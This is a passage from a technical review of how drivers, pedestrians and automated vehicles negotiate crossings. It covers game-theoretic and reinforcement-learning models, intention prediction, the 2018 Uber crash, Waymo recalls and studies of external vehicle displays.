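Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings Are Not in Line With the Nash Equilibrium*, fitted five models to these trials. The simplest was a *logit model*, a standard statistical tool for yes-or-no choices. It adds up the factors that favour crossing and converts the total U into a probability:

U = β₀ + β₁ × time gap + β₂ × waiting time

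probability that the pedestrian goes first = 1 / (1 + e^−U)

The starting value β₀ differs between zebra and unmarked crossings. Nothing in the model represents the driver's choices.

The other four were games, made by combining two sets of payoffs with two ways of solving them. The first set was slightly modified from earlier work by Wu and colleagues. It includes the time each player loses and a risk equal to one divided by the car's time to arrival, and it treats places with and without a zebra crossing the same. For the second set, Kalantari and colleagues changed the payoffs so that a player who waits no longer bears any risk, a player who goes first without priority bears extra risk, and a stand-off in which both wait can be worse for a player than letting the other pass. They solved each set once as a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium and once with a model of human deliberation called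 *dual accumulation*.

The revised payoffs with dual accumulation fitted best. Their typical error (root mean squared error) was 70 per cent lower than the baseline's at zebra crossings and 67 per cent lower at unmarked ones. The baseline used the original payoffs, solved as a mixed equilibrium. The logit model came second at both types of crossing.

Those percentages slightly overstate the winning model's advantage, because a baseline that doesn't distinguish zebra crossings from unmarked ones is easy to beat when the zebra matters so much. Comparing the two solution methods on the same payoffs is more informative. At unmarked crossings, the revised payoffs produced the best of the five models when solved with dual accumulation and the worst when solved with the mixed equilibrium. The logit model's second place is also a challenge for game theory, since it outperformed three of the four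 game models without representing a second player.

Simple models can be improved further without adding a game. Tian, Markkula and colleagues, in *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic*, base a logit model on how fast the image of an approaching car expands in the pedestrian's eye. For a car of width w at distance Z and speed v, this rate is

w × v / (Z² + w²/4)

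When a car 1.95 metres wide is 4 seconds away and travelling at 30 kilometres an hour, its image in a pedestrian's eye grows by about 0.015 radians per second. At 60, the image grows about half as fast, because the car is twice as far away. The model therefore predicts that people will be more willing to cross in front of the faster car, even though both cars would arrive in 4 seconds. Experiments have found this risky habit in real pedestrians. Tian and colleagues also assume that pedestrians compare gaps in a stream of traffic and tend to refuse one that looks no better than a gap they have already turned down. The model predicted crossing decisions well in two sets of simulator data, but it covers only the pedestrian, so it can't show how a driver would respond.

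### How dual accumulation works

Golman, Bhatia and Kane developed dual accumulation in *The Dual Accumulator Model of Strategic Deliberation and Decision Making* (2019) to describe how people think through a game. A person keeps a running total of how attractive each of their own actions is, and a running estimate of how attractive each of the other player's actions is to that player. These totals affect each other, so crossing looks better to a pedestrian if the driver seems likely to yield, and the pedestrian expects yielding to look better to the driver if the pedestrian seems likely to cross.

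In this invented zebra crossing, higher numbers are better, and each cell gives the pedestrian's payoff first.

| | Driver yields | Driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian yields | −2, −2 | −1, 1 |
| Pedestrian goes | 2, −1 | −4, −6 |

Every action starts with a value of zero, so each player seems equally likely to go or yield. In each round, the model calculates what every action would earn on average, given the other player's current probabilities. Going would earn the pedestrian 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1, and yielding would earn −1.5. The value V of an action then moves part of the way towards this average:

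new V(a) = m × old V(a) + (1 − m) × Σ P(b) × v(a, b)

Here v(a, b) is the payoff from action a when the other player does b, P(b) is the current probability of b, and m is the share of the old value that carries over. Finally, the model turns values into probabilities:

P(a) = e^(λV(a)) / Σ e^(λV(a′))

The sum runs over all of that player's actions. If λ is zero, the player chooses at random, and the larger it is, the more reliably they choose the better action. With m = 1/2 and λ = 1, the example develops like this:

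| Round | Chance that the pedestrian goes | Chance that the driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 56% | 38% |
| 2 | 69% | 27% |
| 3 | 81% | 15% |
| Settled | 98% | 1% |

A small initial advantage for the pedestrian grows because each player's change of mind encourages the other to change too. In the original model, each player imagines one of the other's possible actions at a time, chosen at random. Kalantari and colleagues instead averaged over all the possible actions, and stopped calculating when the probabilities changed by less than 0.001 between rounds.

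This connects dual accumulation to older ideas in behavioural game theory, the branch that starts from how people actually play. When the values in the averaged version stop changing, each action's value equals its average payoff, and each player chooses better actions more often according to the exponential rule. Economists call this state a *logit quantal response equilibrium*. Players in it make mistakes, mostly ones that reduce their payoff only slightly, and each allows for the other's mistakes. Dual accumulation adds a starting point, which determines which equilibrium the players reach when there are several, and a number of rounds, which can represent thinking time.

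*Level-k reasoning* drops the requirement that the players' expectations match. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, a level-1 player picks the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player picks the best reply to level 1, and so on. In the table above, a level-1 pedestrian who expects the driver to choose at random would go, but one who expects the driver to hold their speed would yield. Predictions can therefore depend heavily on the rule assumed for level 0. Some vehicle planners try to estimate another road user's level.

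According to Kalantari and colleagues, Golman, Bhatia and Kane found that dual accumulation predicted new choices in laboratory games more accurately than quantal response equilibrium, level-k reasoning and two other models.

### Do people really not play Nash?

The evidence in the 2023 comparison supports a narrower claim than its title, which says that drivers and pedestrians are not in line with the Nash equilibrium. Each game has three equilibria, as Chicken does, and the researchers tested only the mixed one.

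In the zebra example, the mixed equilibrium has the pedestrian going 37.5 per cent of the time and the driver 57 per cent. Dual accumulation instead ends up very close to a pure Nash equilibrium of the same game, in which the pedestrian goes and the driver yields. People at the zebra crossing did the same whenever the gap was longer than 3 seconds. A quantal response equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium as λ grows, so the winning model is better described as a noisy version of Nash equilibrium than as its opposite.

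The mixed equilibrium also responds to priority rules in a strange way. In the Chicken game priced in seconds, yielding cost 4 seconds and a crash 100, so the pedestrian went with probability 4/100. Suppose that a zebra crossing costs the driver a further 2 seconds whenever they go. To keep the driver indifferent, the pedestrian's probability p must now satisfy

100 × p + 2 = 4, which gives p = 2/100

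At equilibrium, a rule meant to protect pedestrians has halved how often they go. The published formulas for the revised payoffs also make the pedestrian less likely to go first at a zebra crossing than at an unmarked one, if the other values are held fixed. Kalantari and colleagues fitted both crossing types with the same parameters, so the equilibrium version was bound to be a poor fit for data in which pedestrians were more likely to go first at the zebra.

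If the driver's penalty rises to 5 seconds, the formula gives a probability below zero, which means the mixed equilibrium has disappeared. Yielding is now better for the driver whatever the pedestrian does, so the only equilibrium left is for the pedestrian to go and the driver to yield. Kalantari and colleagues excluded parameter values that produced probabilities outside 0 to 1, so they excluded the cases where Nash reasoning gives the most sensible answer for a zebra crossing.

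They anticipate part of this objection. They accept that other payoffs might narrow the difference, but doubt that any mixed-strategy model would beat theirs, because a player's mixed strategy depends only on the opposing player's payoffs. This is a good argument against predicting behaviour from mixed equilibria, but it doesn't rule out a model that picks a pure equilibrium according to who has priority, and they didn't test one.

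The fitting method is another reason for caution. The best model had separate payoff parameters for each pair, estimated from that pair's 40 trials, so differences between people could appear as differences in payoffs. The model still scored best on measures that penalise extra parameters, but predicting the choices of pairs whose data were not used to fit it would have been a harder test.

Kalantari, Lin and colleagues (2025) also tested the game models on data from real streets in *Testing the Validity of Multiparticipant Distributed Simulation for Understanding and Modeling Road User Interaction*. They recorded two zebra crossings in Leeds for a week each and extracted 562 encounters between a car and one pedestrian or a couple. When they fitted the models to these encounters, the ranking was similar but not identical to the one from the simulator. The models remain untested outside the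 laboratory at unmarked crossings, where the equilibrium with revised payoffs had done worst.

Dual accumulation also predicts timing poorly. The number of rounds it needed was only weakly correlated (0.21) with how long pedestrians took to start crossing, and accounted for less than 5 per cent of the variation. One likely reason is that the model's inputs, the gap and the crossing type, are fixed at the start. Real drivers brake or accelerate while pedestrians are deciding, and pedestrians respond. In the paired-simulator study *Using distributed simulations to investigate driver-pedestrian interactions and kinematic cues*, drivers' braking and slight sideways movements influenced pedestrians' decisions more than the zebra crossing did.

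### Five habits that a model should explain

In *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration of computational psychological theory* (2023), Markkula, Lin and colleagues instead listed five things that drivers and pedestrians are known to do, then looked for the simplest model that could produce them.

Drivers show two of the habits. In *priority assertion*, a driver speeds up to avoid giving way. In *short-stopping*, a driver brakes harder than necessary, and so stops well short of the crossing, to encourage the pedestrian to go. Pedestrians show the other three. They hesitate before crossing in front of a car that is yielding, they hesitate before crossing in front of one that isn't, and they often respond to a yielding car by setting off before it has stopped.

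In the basic version of the model, a road user repeatedly considers small changes in speed or acceleration, predicts where each would lead in half a second, and scores the result. Progress raises the score, while effort, discomfort, being on a collision course and breaking priority rules lower it. This version produced early acceptance and hesitation in front of a yielding car, but it never produced the driver's two habits or hesitation in front of a car that keeps going.

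Markkula and colleagues then added a *theory of mind*, meaning an estimate of what the other person intends. For each of their own possible actions a, the road user considers the other's possible behaviours b, which here are going first and going second. The value of the action is an average over these:

V(a) = Σ P(b | a) × V(a | b)

V(a | b) is how good action a is if the other does b, and P(b | a) is the probability of b if the road user does a. This probability depends on how the other has been moving and on what would be best for them:

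P(b | a) = e^(A(b | a)) / Σ e^(A(b′ | a))

A(b | a) = β₁ × value of b to the other, given a + β₂ × evidence for b from their movement

The first formula is the same exponential rule as in dual accumulation. In the most elaborate versions, the value of action b to the other road user depends on one's own action a, so road users take into account that their actions can change what the other will do.

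In principle, this can explain short-stopping. Suppose the pedestrian has a 50 per cent chance of crossing promptly if the driver brakes gently, and a 90 per cent chance if the driver brakes hard. The driver values a prompt crossing at 0.6 and a pedestrian who stays put at 0.1, and braking hard lowers either value by 0.1. Gentle braking is then worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35, and hard braking 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.45, so the driver brakes hard. If hard braking didn't make a prompt crossing more likely, it would be worth only 0.25.

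Yet theory of mind alone did not produce short-stopping. Looking only half a second ahead, the simulated driver saw almost no effect of harder braking on the pedestrian, and no benefit from a crossing that would finish seconds later. Markkula and colleagues therefore replaced the half-second score with a long-term one. For each order of access, it adds up the progress and effort expected from now on, counts later rewards for less, and subtracts any penalty for breaking a priority rule:

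value of an order = ∫ (rewards − costs at time t) × discount(t) dt − priority penalty

The road user then chooses the better of the two crossing orders. When the model included long-term value and a theory of mind that accounted for the effect of one's own actions, simulated drivers stopped short and, to a modest degree, asserted priority.

The remaining habit to explain was hesitation in front of a car that isn't yielding. Some of the versions with short-term value and theory of mind had shown it, but none of those that could produce the other four habits did. Adding random errors in perception solved this problem. Suppose a pedestrian needs 3 seconds to cross and the car is 4 seconds away. If they misjudge this as 5.5 seconds, crossing looks about as good as before, but if they misjudge it as 2.5 seconds, they expect to be run over if they cross. The two errors are equally large, but the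 second changes the value of crossing much more, so on average an uncertain pedestrian finds crossing less attractive and slows down. When the researchers added random errors directly to the values instead, walking speed only fluctuated.

The last two additions concern time. *Bayesian perception* means that road users combine each noisy glimpse with what they already believe about the other's position and speed. The model does this with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object from imperfect measurements. *Evidence accumulation* means that they don't act as soon as an action looks slightly better, but let its advantage build up:

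accumulated value now = (1 − Δt/T) × accumulated value before + (Δt/T) × V(a)

Δt is the time between updates, and T sets how slowly opinions change. The road user takes a new action only when its accumulated value exceeds the value of continuing as before by a fixed threshold.

| Assumption | What it added |
|---|---|
| Value half a second ahead | Early acceptance of yielding; hesitation in front of a yielding car |
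| Long-term value with a theory of mind that includes one's own influence | Short-stopping; modest priority assertion |
| Noise in perception | Hesitation in front of a car that isn't yielding |
| Bayesian perception with evidence accumulation | Realistic timing of crossings |

The evidence for the last row comes from an experiment with scripted cars. In 7,200 trials, sixty people in the Leeds pedestrian simulator decided whether to cross between two approaching vehicles. The gap between the vehicles was 2 to 5 seconds, and in many trials the second one yielded. People tended to cross either soon after the first vehicle had passed or when the second had almost stopped, so the crossing times had two peaks. Only versions of the model with both Bayesian perception and evidence accumulation reproduced these peaks.

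Markkula and colleagues used these trials to choose between versions of the model, so the 1,280 trials of the paired experiment are a fairer test of the chosen version. They simulated drivers and pedestrians meeting under the same conditions as in that experiment, without fitting anything to its results. The model predicted well how the pedestrian's chance of going first depended on the gap and the zebra crossing. It also predicted that, without clear pedestrian priority, the car nearly always goes first when both would arrive at the same moment, which matches real traffic. In Sequential Chicken, a similar result depended on the rule for choosing an equilibrium, but Markkula and colleagues did not build this result into their model.

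The researchers helped these predictions by removing, before the comparison, parameter settings that made some simulated road users stand still indefinitely. They attribute this problem mainly to their formula for accumulating evidence. The simulated population also included settings that had shown only three of the five habits in earlier tests, so although the model reproduces all five, the results don't show that any one person has them all.

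Markkula and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in their model. Simulated drivers speed up much less than real ones when asserting priority, perhaps because real drivers also want to spare the pedestrian a wait. An entirely different theory might fit equally well, such as one in which people follow learned rules of thumb without predicting anything. The model also covers only one driver and one pedestrian on straight paths at right angles. The researchers conclude that building such models by hand is approaching its limits.

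### Learning to cross with human limits

One alternative is to specify what a person can perceive and do and what they want, and let a computer find the behaviour that follows. The usual framework is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, which the first section mentioned as a way to plan for a vehicle. It has five main parts:

- the states, such as everyone's true position and speed;
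- the actions open to the decision-maker;
- the transition rule T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- the reward for each step;
- the observations, with O(o | s′), the probability of observing o in state s′.

The decision-maker sees only the observations, never the state itself, and uses them to update its belief b after every action:

new b(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

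The sum predicts where things should be by now, and O corrects that prediction using the decision-maker's latest observation. The aim is to find a policy that maximizes the expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less.

*Bounded optimality* is the idea that people behave nearly as well as possible given their limits. A pedestrian who hesitates may be making the best choice for someone with imperfect eyesight who can change speed only from one step to the next. Researchers can model this hesitation without programming it directly. They build the limits into a simulated road user and train it with reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions repeatedly and gradually favours those that bring more reward.

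In *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*, Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025) trained a simulated pedestrian and driver together in this way, so that each adapted to the other. The pedestrian earned points for crossing quickly, and the driver for getting past the crossing quickly. Both lost points for a collision, and the driver also lost points for not yielding at the zebra crossing.

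The researchers compared versions of the model with and without two kinds of limit. With visual limits, the pedestrian and driver each see the other's position less accurately at a distance. The pedestrian also chooses where to look and sees less accurately away from that direction. With motor limits, the pedestrian can change speed only from step to step and is penalized for effort, while the driver's actual acceleration lags behind the intended acceleration.

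The data was recorded at a zebra crossing in Leeds. From 311 pedestrians and 49,167 vehicles, the researchers kept only 34 interactions of 6 seconds each, to be sure that nobody else was influencing the pedestrian and the vehicle. They also trained a neural network to copy the recorded movements directly, a method called *behavioural cloning*. In the table, lower numbers are better. The first column measures how badly the simulated speeds, distances and other features match the real ones (as a negative log-likelihood), and the other two give the distance between simulated and real positions.

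| Model | Mismatch in behaviour | Average error | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.92 | 5.92 m | 11.54 m |
| No limits | 3.57 | 5.17 m | 11.79 m |
| Visual limits | 3.28 | 4.60 m | 11.36 m |
| Motor limits | 3.19 | 5.61 m | 9.41 m |
| Both | 2.42 | 2.87 m | 5.41 m |

Without motor limits, the simulated pedestrians always went first, because dashing across carried no penalty. With motor limits alone, drivers braked too early and too sharply, and adding visual limits made them brake more smoothly. The combined model had more adjustable parameters than the other learned versions, but the models' ranking stayed the same when the researchers fitted them to two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest.

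Beating behavioural cloning on 34 interactions is a modest achievement, because imitation needs many examples. It is also weak evidence of how the models would compare with networks trained on millions of recorded movements. Even the best model was more than 5 metres off at the end, and it usually predicted that the pedestrian would go first in encounters where the car had gone first. Each kind of limit combines several assumptions, so the comparison can't show which assumptions matter.

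The earlier comparison showed only that the mixed Nash equilibrium of a single choice between going and yielding describes people poorly. If this method's joint training succeeds completely, the two policies also form a Nash equilibrium, but in a game that unfolds over several seconds between people who see and move imperfectly. That equilibrium may describe people much better.

Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) aimed to cover a wider range of situations in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*. Their simulated pedestrian crosses roads with several lanes and many cars in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Every 0.3 seconds, it chooses whether to stop, walk, run or step back. It gets noisy information about only the two nearest approaching cars in each lane, and a change of movement takes effect after about a third of a second. It gains 40 points for reaching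 the other side and loses 120 for a collision, with small penalties for time taken, near misses, running and stepping back.

The researchers checked for ten behaviours described in earlier studies and report that the trained pedestrian showed them all. In denser traffic, for example, it more often hesitated, abandoned crossings it had begun, and crossed in stages. It reached the other side in 82.3 per cent of 10,000 attempts, didn't cross in time in 10.2 per cent, and was hit in 7.5 per cent. CARLA's standard pedestrian was hit in 23.3 per cent. On a map not used in its training, the trained pedestrian succeeded almost as often (82.1 per cent) but was hit more often (9.5 per cent). Further training on that map raised successes to 86.3 per cent and cut collisions to 8.2 per cent.

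A collision rate of 7.5 per cent is still far above the human rate. Somebody who crossed the road twice a day at that rate would be hit about once a week. The rate is high partly because the researchers turned off the cars' yielding to pedestrians during training, so that the pedestrian couldn't rely on it. This also means that most of what the pedestrian learned was one-sided adaptation, not interaction in the sense used here.

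The evidence for one of the ten habits, growing impatience, is weak. The researchers repeatedly offered the simulated pedestrian the same gap, and the share of trials in which it had accepted one rose over time. But that share would rise even if the chance of accepting each gap stayed the same, because the pedestrian had more opportunities to cross. Whether real pedestrians grow impatient is also disputed. Kalantari and colleagues assumed that pedestrians who have waited longer are more cautious, and Tian and colleagues cite a review that found too little evidence for a simple relationship between waiting and risk-taking.

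Pedestrian models that learn from rewards also share a difficulty with game theory, because researchers must choose the rewards just as they must choose payoffs in a game. Wang, Ebel and colleagues set the rewards by hand and compared the results with human behaviour mainly by checking that the trends ran in the same direction. Wang, Dogar and Markkula estimated the visual and motor limits from data but set the penalty for time themselves. When they tried to estimate that penalty as well, training took much longer and became less stable.

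## How do pedestrian and vehicle read each other's intentions?

In Markkula and colleagues' model, a driver and a pedestrian each estimate what the other intends, partly from how the other is moving. An automated vehicle has to do this using cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The pedestrian has to estimate the intentions of a vehicle that may have nobody in the driver's seat.

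### Estimating whether someone will cross

The vehicle's software can use a person's position, speed, gaze, posture and gestures, but none of these is reliable alone. Someone standing at the kerb may be waiting for a taxi, and someone who looks at an approaching vehicle may be about to cross or may have decided to let it pass. Gestures help little because pedestrians mostly use them to say thank you.

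Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to a series of cues in the form of odds. Suppose the software puts the probability that a person will cross at 30 per cent, which is odds of 3 to 7. The person then takes a step forward, which is four times as likely from someone who is about to cross as from someone who isn't. The rule multiplies the odds by four:

3/7 × 4 = 12/7, which is a probability of 12/19, or about 63 per cent

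Standing still is also evidence of whether a pedestrian is about to cross. If 40 per cent of people who are about to cross step forward in a given half-second, and 10 per cent of the others do, then 60 per cent of the first group and 90 per cent of the second stay where they are. Half a second without a step therefore multiplies the odds that the pedestrian is about to cross by 60/90, which lowers a probability of 30 per cent to 22 per cent.

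Each further cue should multiply the odds only if it adds new information. Someone who steps forward has usually also leaned and turned their head. Suppose the software treated all three as separate evidence, each four times as likely from someone about to cross as from someone who isn't. Its estimate that the person will cross would jump from 30 to 96 per cent, though the three together may be little more evidence than one. The right multiplier also depends on what the vehicle is doing. Someone who steps towards a car that is already slowing is probably starting to cross, while someone who steps towards a fast one may only want a better view.

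Neural networks can learn from labelled video to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. *Benchmark for Evaluating Pedestrian Action Prediction* (Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2021) compared several. Given about half a second of dashboard video, each network had to predict whether a person would start to cross one to two seconds later. The researchers' own network was right 87 per cent of the time on one collection of videos. On another it was right 85 per cent of the time, but only 58 per cent when the test left out bystanders with no apparent interest in crossing. Later networks have scored higher, but accuracy depends heavily on how many easy cases the test includes.

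At the moment of decision, a single number can do surprisingly well. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Pedestrian Street-Crossing Decision-Making Based on Vehicle Deceleration-Safety Gap*, recorded 2,480 decisions at two zebra crossings without signals in Xi'an, where few drivers slow down to let pedestrians cross. Pedestrians told them that they mainly considered whether the driver could brake safely in time. For a vehicle at speed v and distance d, the braking needed to stop before the crossing is

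v² / (2 × d)

The deceleration a vehicle would need to stop before reaching the pedestrian averaged 0.88 metres per second squared when people crossed and 2.91 when they waited. A rule that predicts a crossing whenever this figure is below 1.13 was right 91 per cent of the time. In the example from the first section, the vehicle was 36 metres away and travelling at 8 metres per second, which gives 0.89, so the rule would predict that the person at the kerb will cross.

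Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold and tested it on the same decisions, all recorded in sunny weather. Their sample was also almost evenly split between people who crossed and people who waited, which is not typical of a real pavement. The rule was wrong about one time in ten for each group. If only 10 of every 100 people near the kerb were going to cross, the rule would correctly flag 9 of them, but it would also flag 9 of the 90 who were not. Half of its warnings would then be false, and a vehicle that braked for every warning would often stop unnecessarily.

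### Losing track of a person

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any marked crossing. The vehicle was driving itself at about 20 metres per second, with a human operator on board to take over if necessary.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report on the crash, the radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 110 metres away. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. So although she was walking steadily across the road, the software kept treating her as a new object that was either standing still or moving along a lane.

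The software also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a marked crossing. In Bayesian terms, this is like starting with a probability of zero, which stays zero however strong the evidence it is multiplied by.

The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed its response by one second, because Uber had programmed it not to brake hard for false alarms. At that speed, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 29 metres to stop. Hard braking even two seconds before the impact would have been enough, so either better prediction or an attentive operator would have helped. The Board gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while looking at a phone, and named Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor.

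An automated vehicle also needs to remember instructions from a person on foot who is directing traffic. In November 2026, Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet, because they might not stay stopped after obeying a police officer's hand signals, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) adds that the recall came after a collision involving a Waymo vehicle that had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

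A police officer's instruction to stop still applies when a passing lorry hides the officer from view, so the software has to keep obeying it. The software also has to determine who is entitled to give instructions. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what the vehicle should do if someone who isn't a police officer waves it through a red light.

An earlier Waymo recall involved misreading why another vehicle had stopped. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes vehicles that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo had designed the software not to hold up buses. According to the explanation quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the software sometimes determined that the vehicle might be in the bus's way and drove on to clear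 the road, when the bus was in fact waiting for children. The software update may not have solved the problem. In November 2026 the regulator opened a new inquiry, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

### What pedestrians can tell from braking

Pedestrians get most of their information about a vehicle from how it moves. The title of a 2021 study by Lee, Madigan and colleagues states its main finding: *Road users rarely use explicit communication techniques when interacting in today's traffic*. Lee and Domeyer's review found two-way cues in 60 per cent of encounters, which is compatible with this finding because the figure includes movement and gaze as well as waving.

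Braking shows that a vehicle is slowing, but not why. In *Hello, is it me you’re Stopping for?*, Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can tell if a car is braking for them or for the traffic ahead. In virtual reality, thirty volunteers stood beside a narrow street with a queue at a red light 34 metres to their left. Two cars approached from the right at 30 miles an hour, three seconds apart, and the volunteers could cross between them if they felt comfortable. The first car always drove past and joined the queue. The second began to brake at the same moment in every trial. In 24 of every 30 trials it stopped 3 metres short of the pedestrian, and in the other six it drove past and joined the queue.

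The two kinds of braking differed little at first. The car slowed by 2.43 metres per second each second when yielding and by 1.52 when joining the queue. After one second, the yielding car was 0.9 metres per second slower and less than half a metre further back.

Many volunteers avoided having to judge whether the second car would yield. In just under half of the trials, they set off as soon as the first car had passed, when the second was still about 40 metres away. In another third of the yielding trials without a light signal, they waited until the car had almost stopped. The informative trials are those in which people set off when the car was 6 to 39 metres away. Without a light signal, they did so in 21 per cent of the trials in which the car yielded and 11 per cent of those in which it did not.

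Lee and colleagues conclude that pedestrians could tell before the car stopped whether it would yield. This is probably right, but the difference slightly overstates their skill, because people also had more time to set off in front of the yielding car. At those rates of braking, it took about 3.9 seconds to cover the distance, while the other car took about 3.0. A vehicle can make it clearer that it will yield by braking harder or earlier than it needs to, as human drivers do when they stop short.

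People can also misread a vehicle that stops because its software can't decide what to do, since it looks much like one that is giving way. In *The Halting Problem* (2023), Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen analysed videos of Tesla and Waymo vehicles in traffic, uploaded by members of the public. Some vehicles failed to yield to others, and some failed to go when others had yielded to them. In the second case each side may wait for the other, and the person who finally moves can't be sure the vehicle won't move too. People tend to upload clips in which something odd happens, so the study can't show how common these failures are.

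### Lights and signs on the vehicle

Many manufacturers and researchers have proposed *external displays*, which are lights, text or symbols meant for people outside the vehicle. When there is no driver to wave a pedestrian across, a display could replace the wave and shorten the wait. Displays seem most useful where it is unclear who has priority. *Communication between Autonomous Vehicles and Pedestrians* (Zhanguzhinova, Makó and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Madigan and colleagues in which a light signal had its greatest effect where there was no zebra crossing.

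Zhanguzhinova and colleagues ran a virtual reality experiment with 51 people. A car approached a crossing with a red light on its bumper, and in two of four scenes it stopped and the light turned green. In the slower of these two scenes, 80 per cent of participants indicated they would cross while the car stood still with its light green. Afterwards, 93 per cent said they would trust such a light, most of them only once they had got used to it. But the light turned green exactly when the car stopped, and every scene included a light, so participants may have been responding only to the stationary car.

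Lee and colleagues did separate the two. In one block of trials, the second car flashed its headlights three times when it began to brake. In another, it showed a slowly pulsing band of cyan light around the windscreen, and in a third it gave no signal. Nobody explained the signals to the participants. British drivers commonly flash their headlights to give way, and pedestrians understand it, although the British Highway Code doesn't allow it.

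| Signal | Set off at 6 to 39 metres, car yielding | Set off at 6 to 39 metres, car joining the queue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 11% |
| Pulsing light band | 21% | 7% |
| Flashing headlights | 34% | 17% |

The flashing headlights got people moving sooner when the car was yielding, as supporters of displays hope, but they also got people moving when it wasn't. Collisions occurred in about 6 per cent of the queue trials with flashing headlights (11 collisions) and 1 per cent of the rest (3 collisions). Only five people were involved in these 14 collisions, so the exact rates mean little. The researchers excluded a sixth person, whom the car hit in 17 of 18 queue trials.

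In this experiment, the flash did not indicate whom the car was stopping for. The car flashed whenever it braked, so the chance that it was stopping for the pedestrian was 80 per cent with or without a flash. The volunteers relied on what a flash means on British roads. They became more cautious as the trials went on, and 13 of the 14 collisions happened in the first two of the three blocks. Pedestrians on a real street cannot safely learn from collisions in this way.

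A display might be safe if it were never wrong, but the software would have to determine, when the vehicle starts to brake, whether it will stop for this person or only for the traffic ahead. A display can also be wrong because of a fault. In an earlier experiment that Lee and colleagues cite, people first got used to a reliable display. When the vehicle later showed the signal but didn't yield, about 30 per cent of them collided with it.

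The pulsing band didn't cause this problem, but it didn't make people cross earlier either. An unfamiliar signal has to be explained before it is useful, and earlier work suggests that explaining it also leads people to trust it too much. In Madigan and colleagues' experiment, roughly a quarter of participants didn't know what the light meant. People can understand text without learning a new signal, but only if they can read the language.

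Colour is also ambiguous. A red light on a vehicle could mean "I am stopping", as brake lights do, or "you should stop", as traffic lights do. Zhanguzhinova and colleagues used red to mean "you should stop", although a study they review found that people associated it with a vehicle that intends to stop. Cyan avoids this confusion because it has no established meaning. When several people can see a display, it is also unclear which of them the message is for.

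Most of the studies that Zhanguzhinova and colleagues review advise against displays that tell pedestrians what to do. This seems sensible, because "walk" implies that the whole road is safe to cross, including other lanes where another driver may not stop. A display could instead confirm only that the vehicle is stopping, and light up once pedestrians can already see it braking. This would save less time, but pedestrians would have less reason to rely on the display instead of watching the vehicle.

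### How a signal changes the outcome

A signal can help bring about the event it announces. In the Chicken game with losses measured in seconds, where yielding loses 4 seconds and a crash counts as a loss of 100, the pedestrian gains by crossing only if the chance that the vehicle will go is below 4 per cent, or odds of 1 to 24. A pedestrian who initially thinks the vehicle is equally likely to go or yield will therefore switch from waiting to crossing only if a signal is more than 24 times as likely to come from a vehicle that will yield as from one that won't.

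As in the leader-follower version of the game, the vehicle does best to yield once the pedestrian has stepped out, and to go if they stay on the kerb. If the pedestrian believes the vehicle's signal, whether it brakes to show it will yield or speeds up to show it will go, their response makes it best for the vehicle to do what it signalled. Any forecast of the pedestrian's behaviour that the software made before signalling is then out of date.

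Pedestrians have more reason to believe some signals than others. Even a vehicle that is prepared to yield would save 4 seconds if the pedestrian believed it wouldn't stop, so a display reading "not stopping" would be an easy bluff. A vehicle loses time by braking, so braking is harder to use as a bluff.

*Sequential Chicken* allows players to communicate only through their positions. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* makes communication a separate part of the model. Each of two merging drivers has a plan for the next four seconds and a belief about where the other will be at 16 moments during that time. Each belief is a bell curve over positions, and the driver updates it by watching the other's speed. If the other is moving at speed v, then in t seconds they should be v × t further on, and

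new expected distance = (1 − w) × old expected distance + w × v × t

The weight w is between 0 and 1, and is larger when the old belief was less certain. If a driver expected the other road user to travel 20 metres in the next two seconds, but now sees them moving at 9 metres per second, the new observation implies 18 metres. With w at one half, the driver would lower the estimate to 19 metres.

The driver then calculates the probability of a collision at each of the 16 moments and takes the highest as the risk of the current plan. If this risk stays below a personal threshold, the driver keeps the plan without looking for a better one. If it exceeds the threshold, the driver makes a new plan, starting from the old one. The new plan changes how the driver moves. The other driver sees this and updates their own belief, which changes the risk they perceive.

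In one simulation, two cars approached a merge at 10 metres per second, level with each other. One driver's threshold was a 40 per cent risk of collision and the other's was 60 per cent. The more cautious driver slowed down first. This lowered the risk for the other driver, who braked only briefly, then accelerated and merged first. The order resulted from one driver reacting sooner and the other noticing, without either having chosen it in advance.

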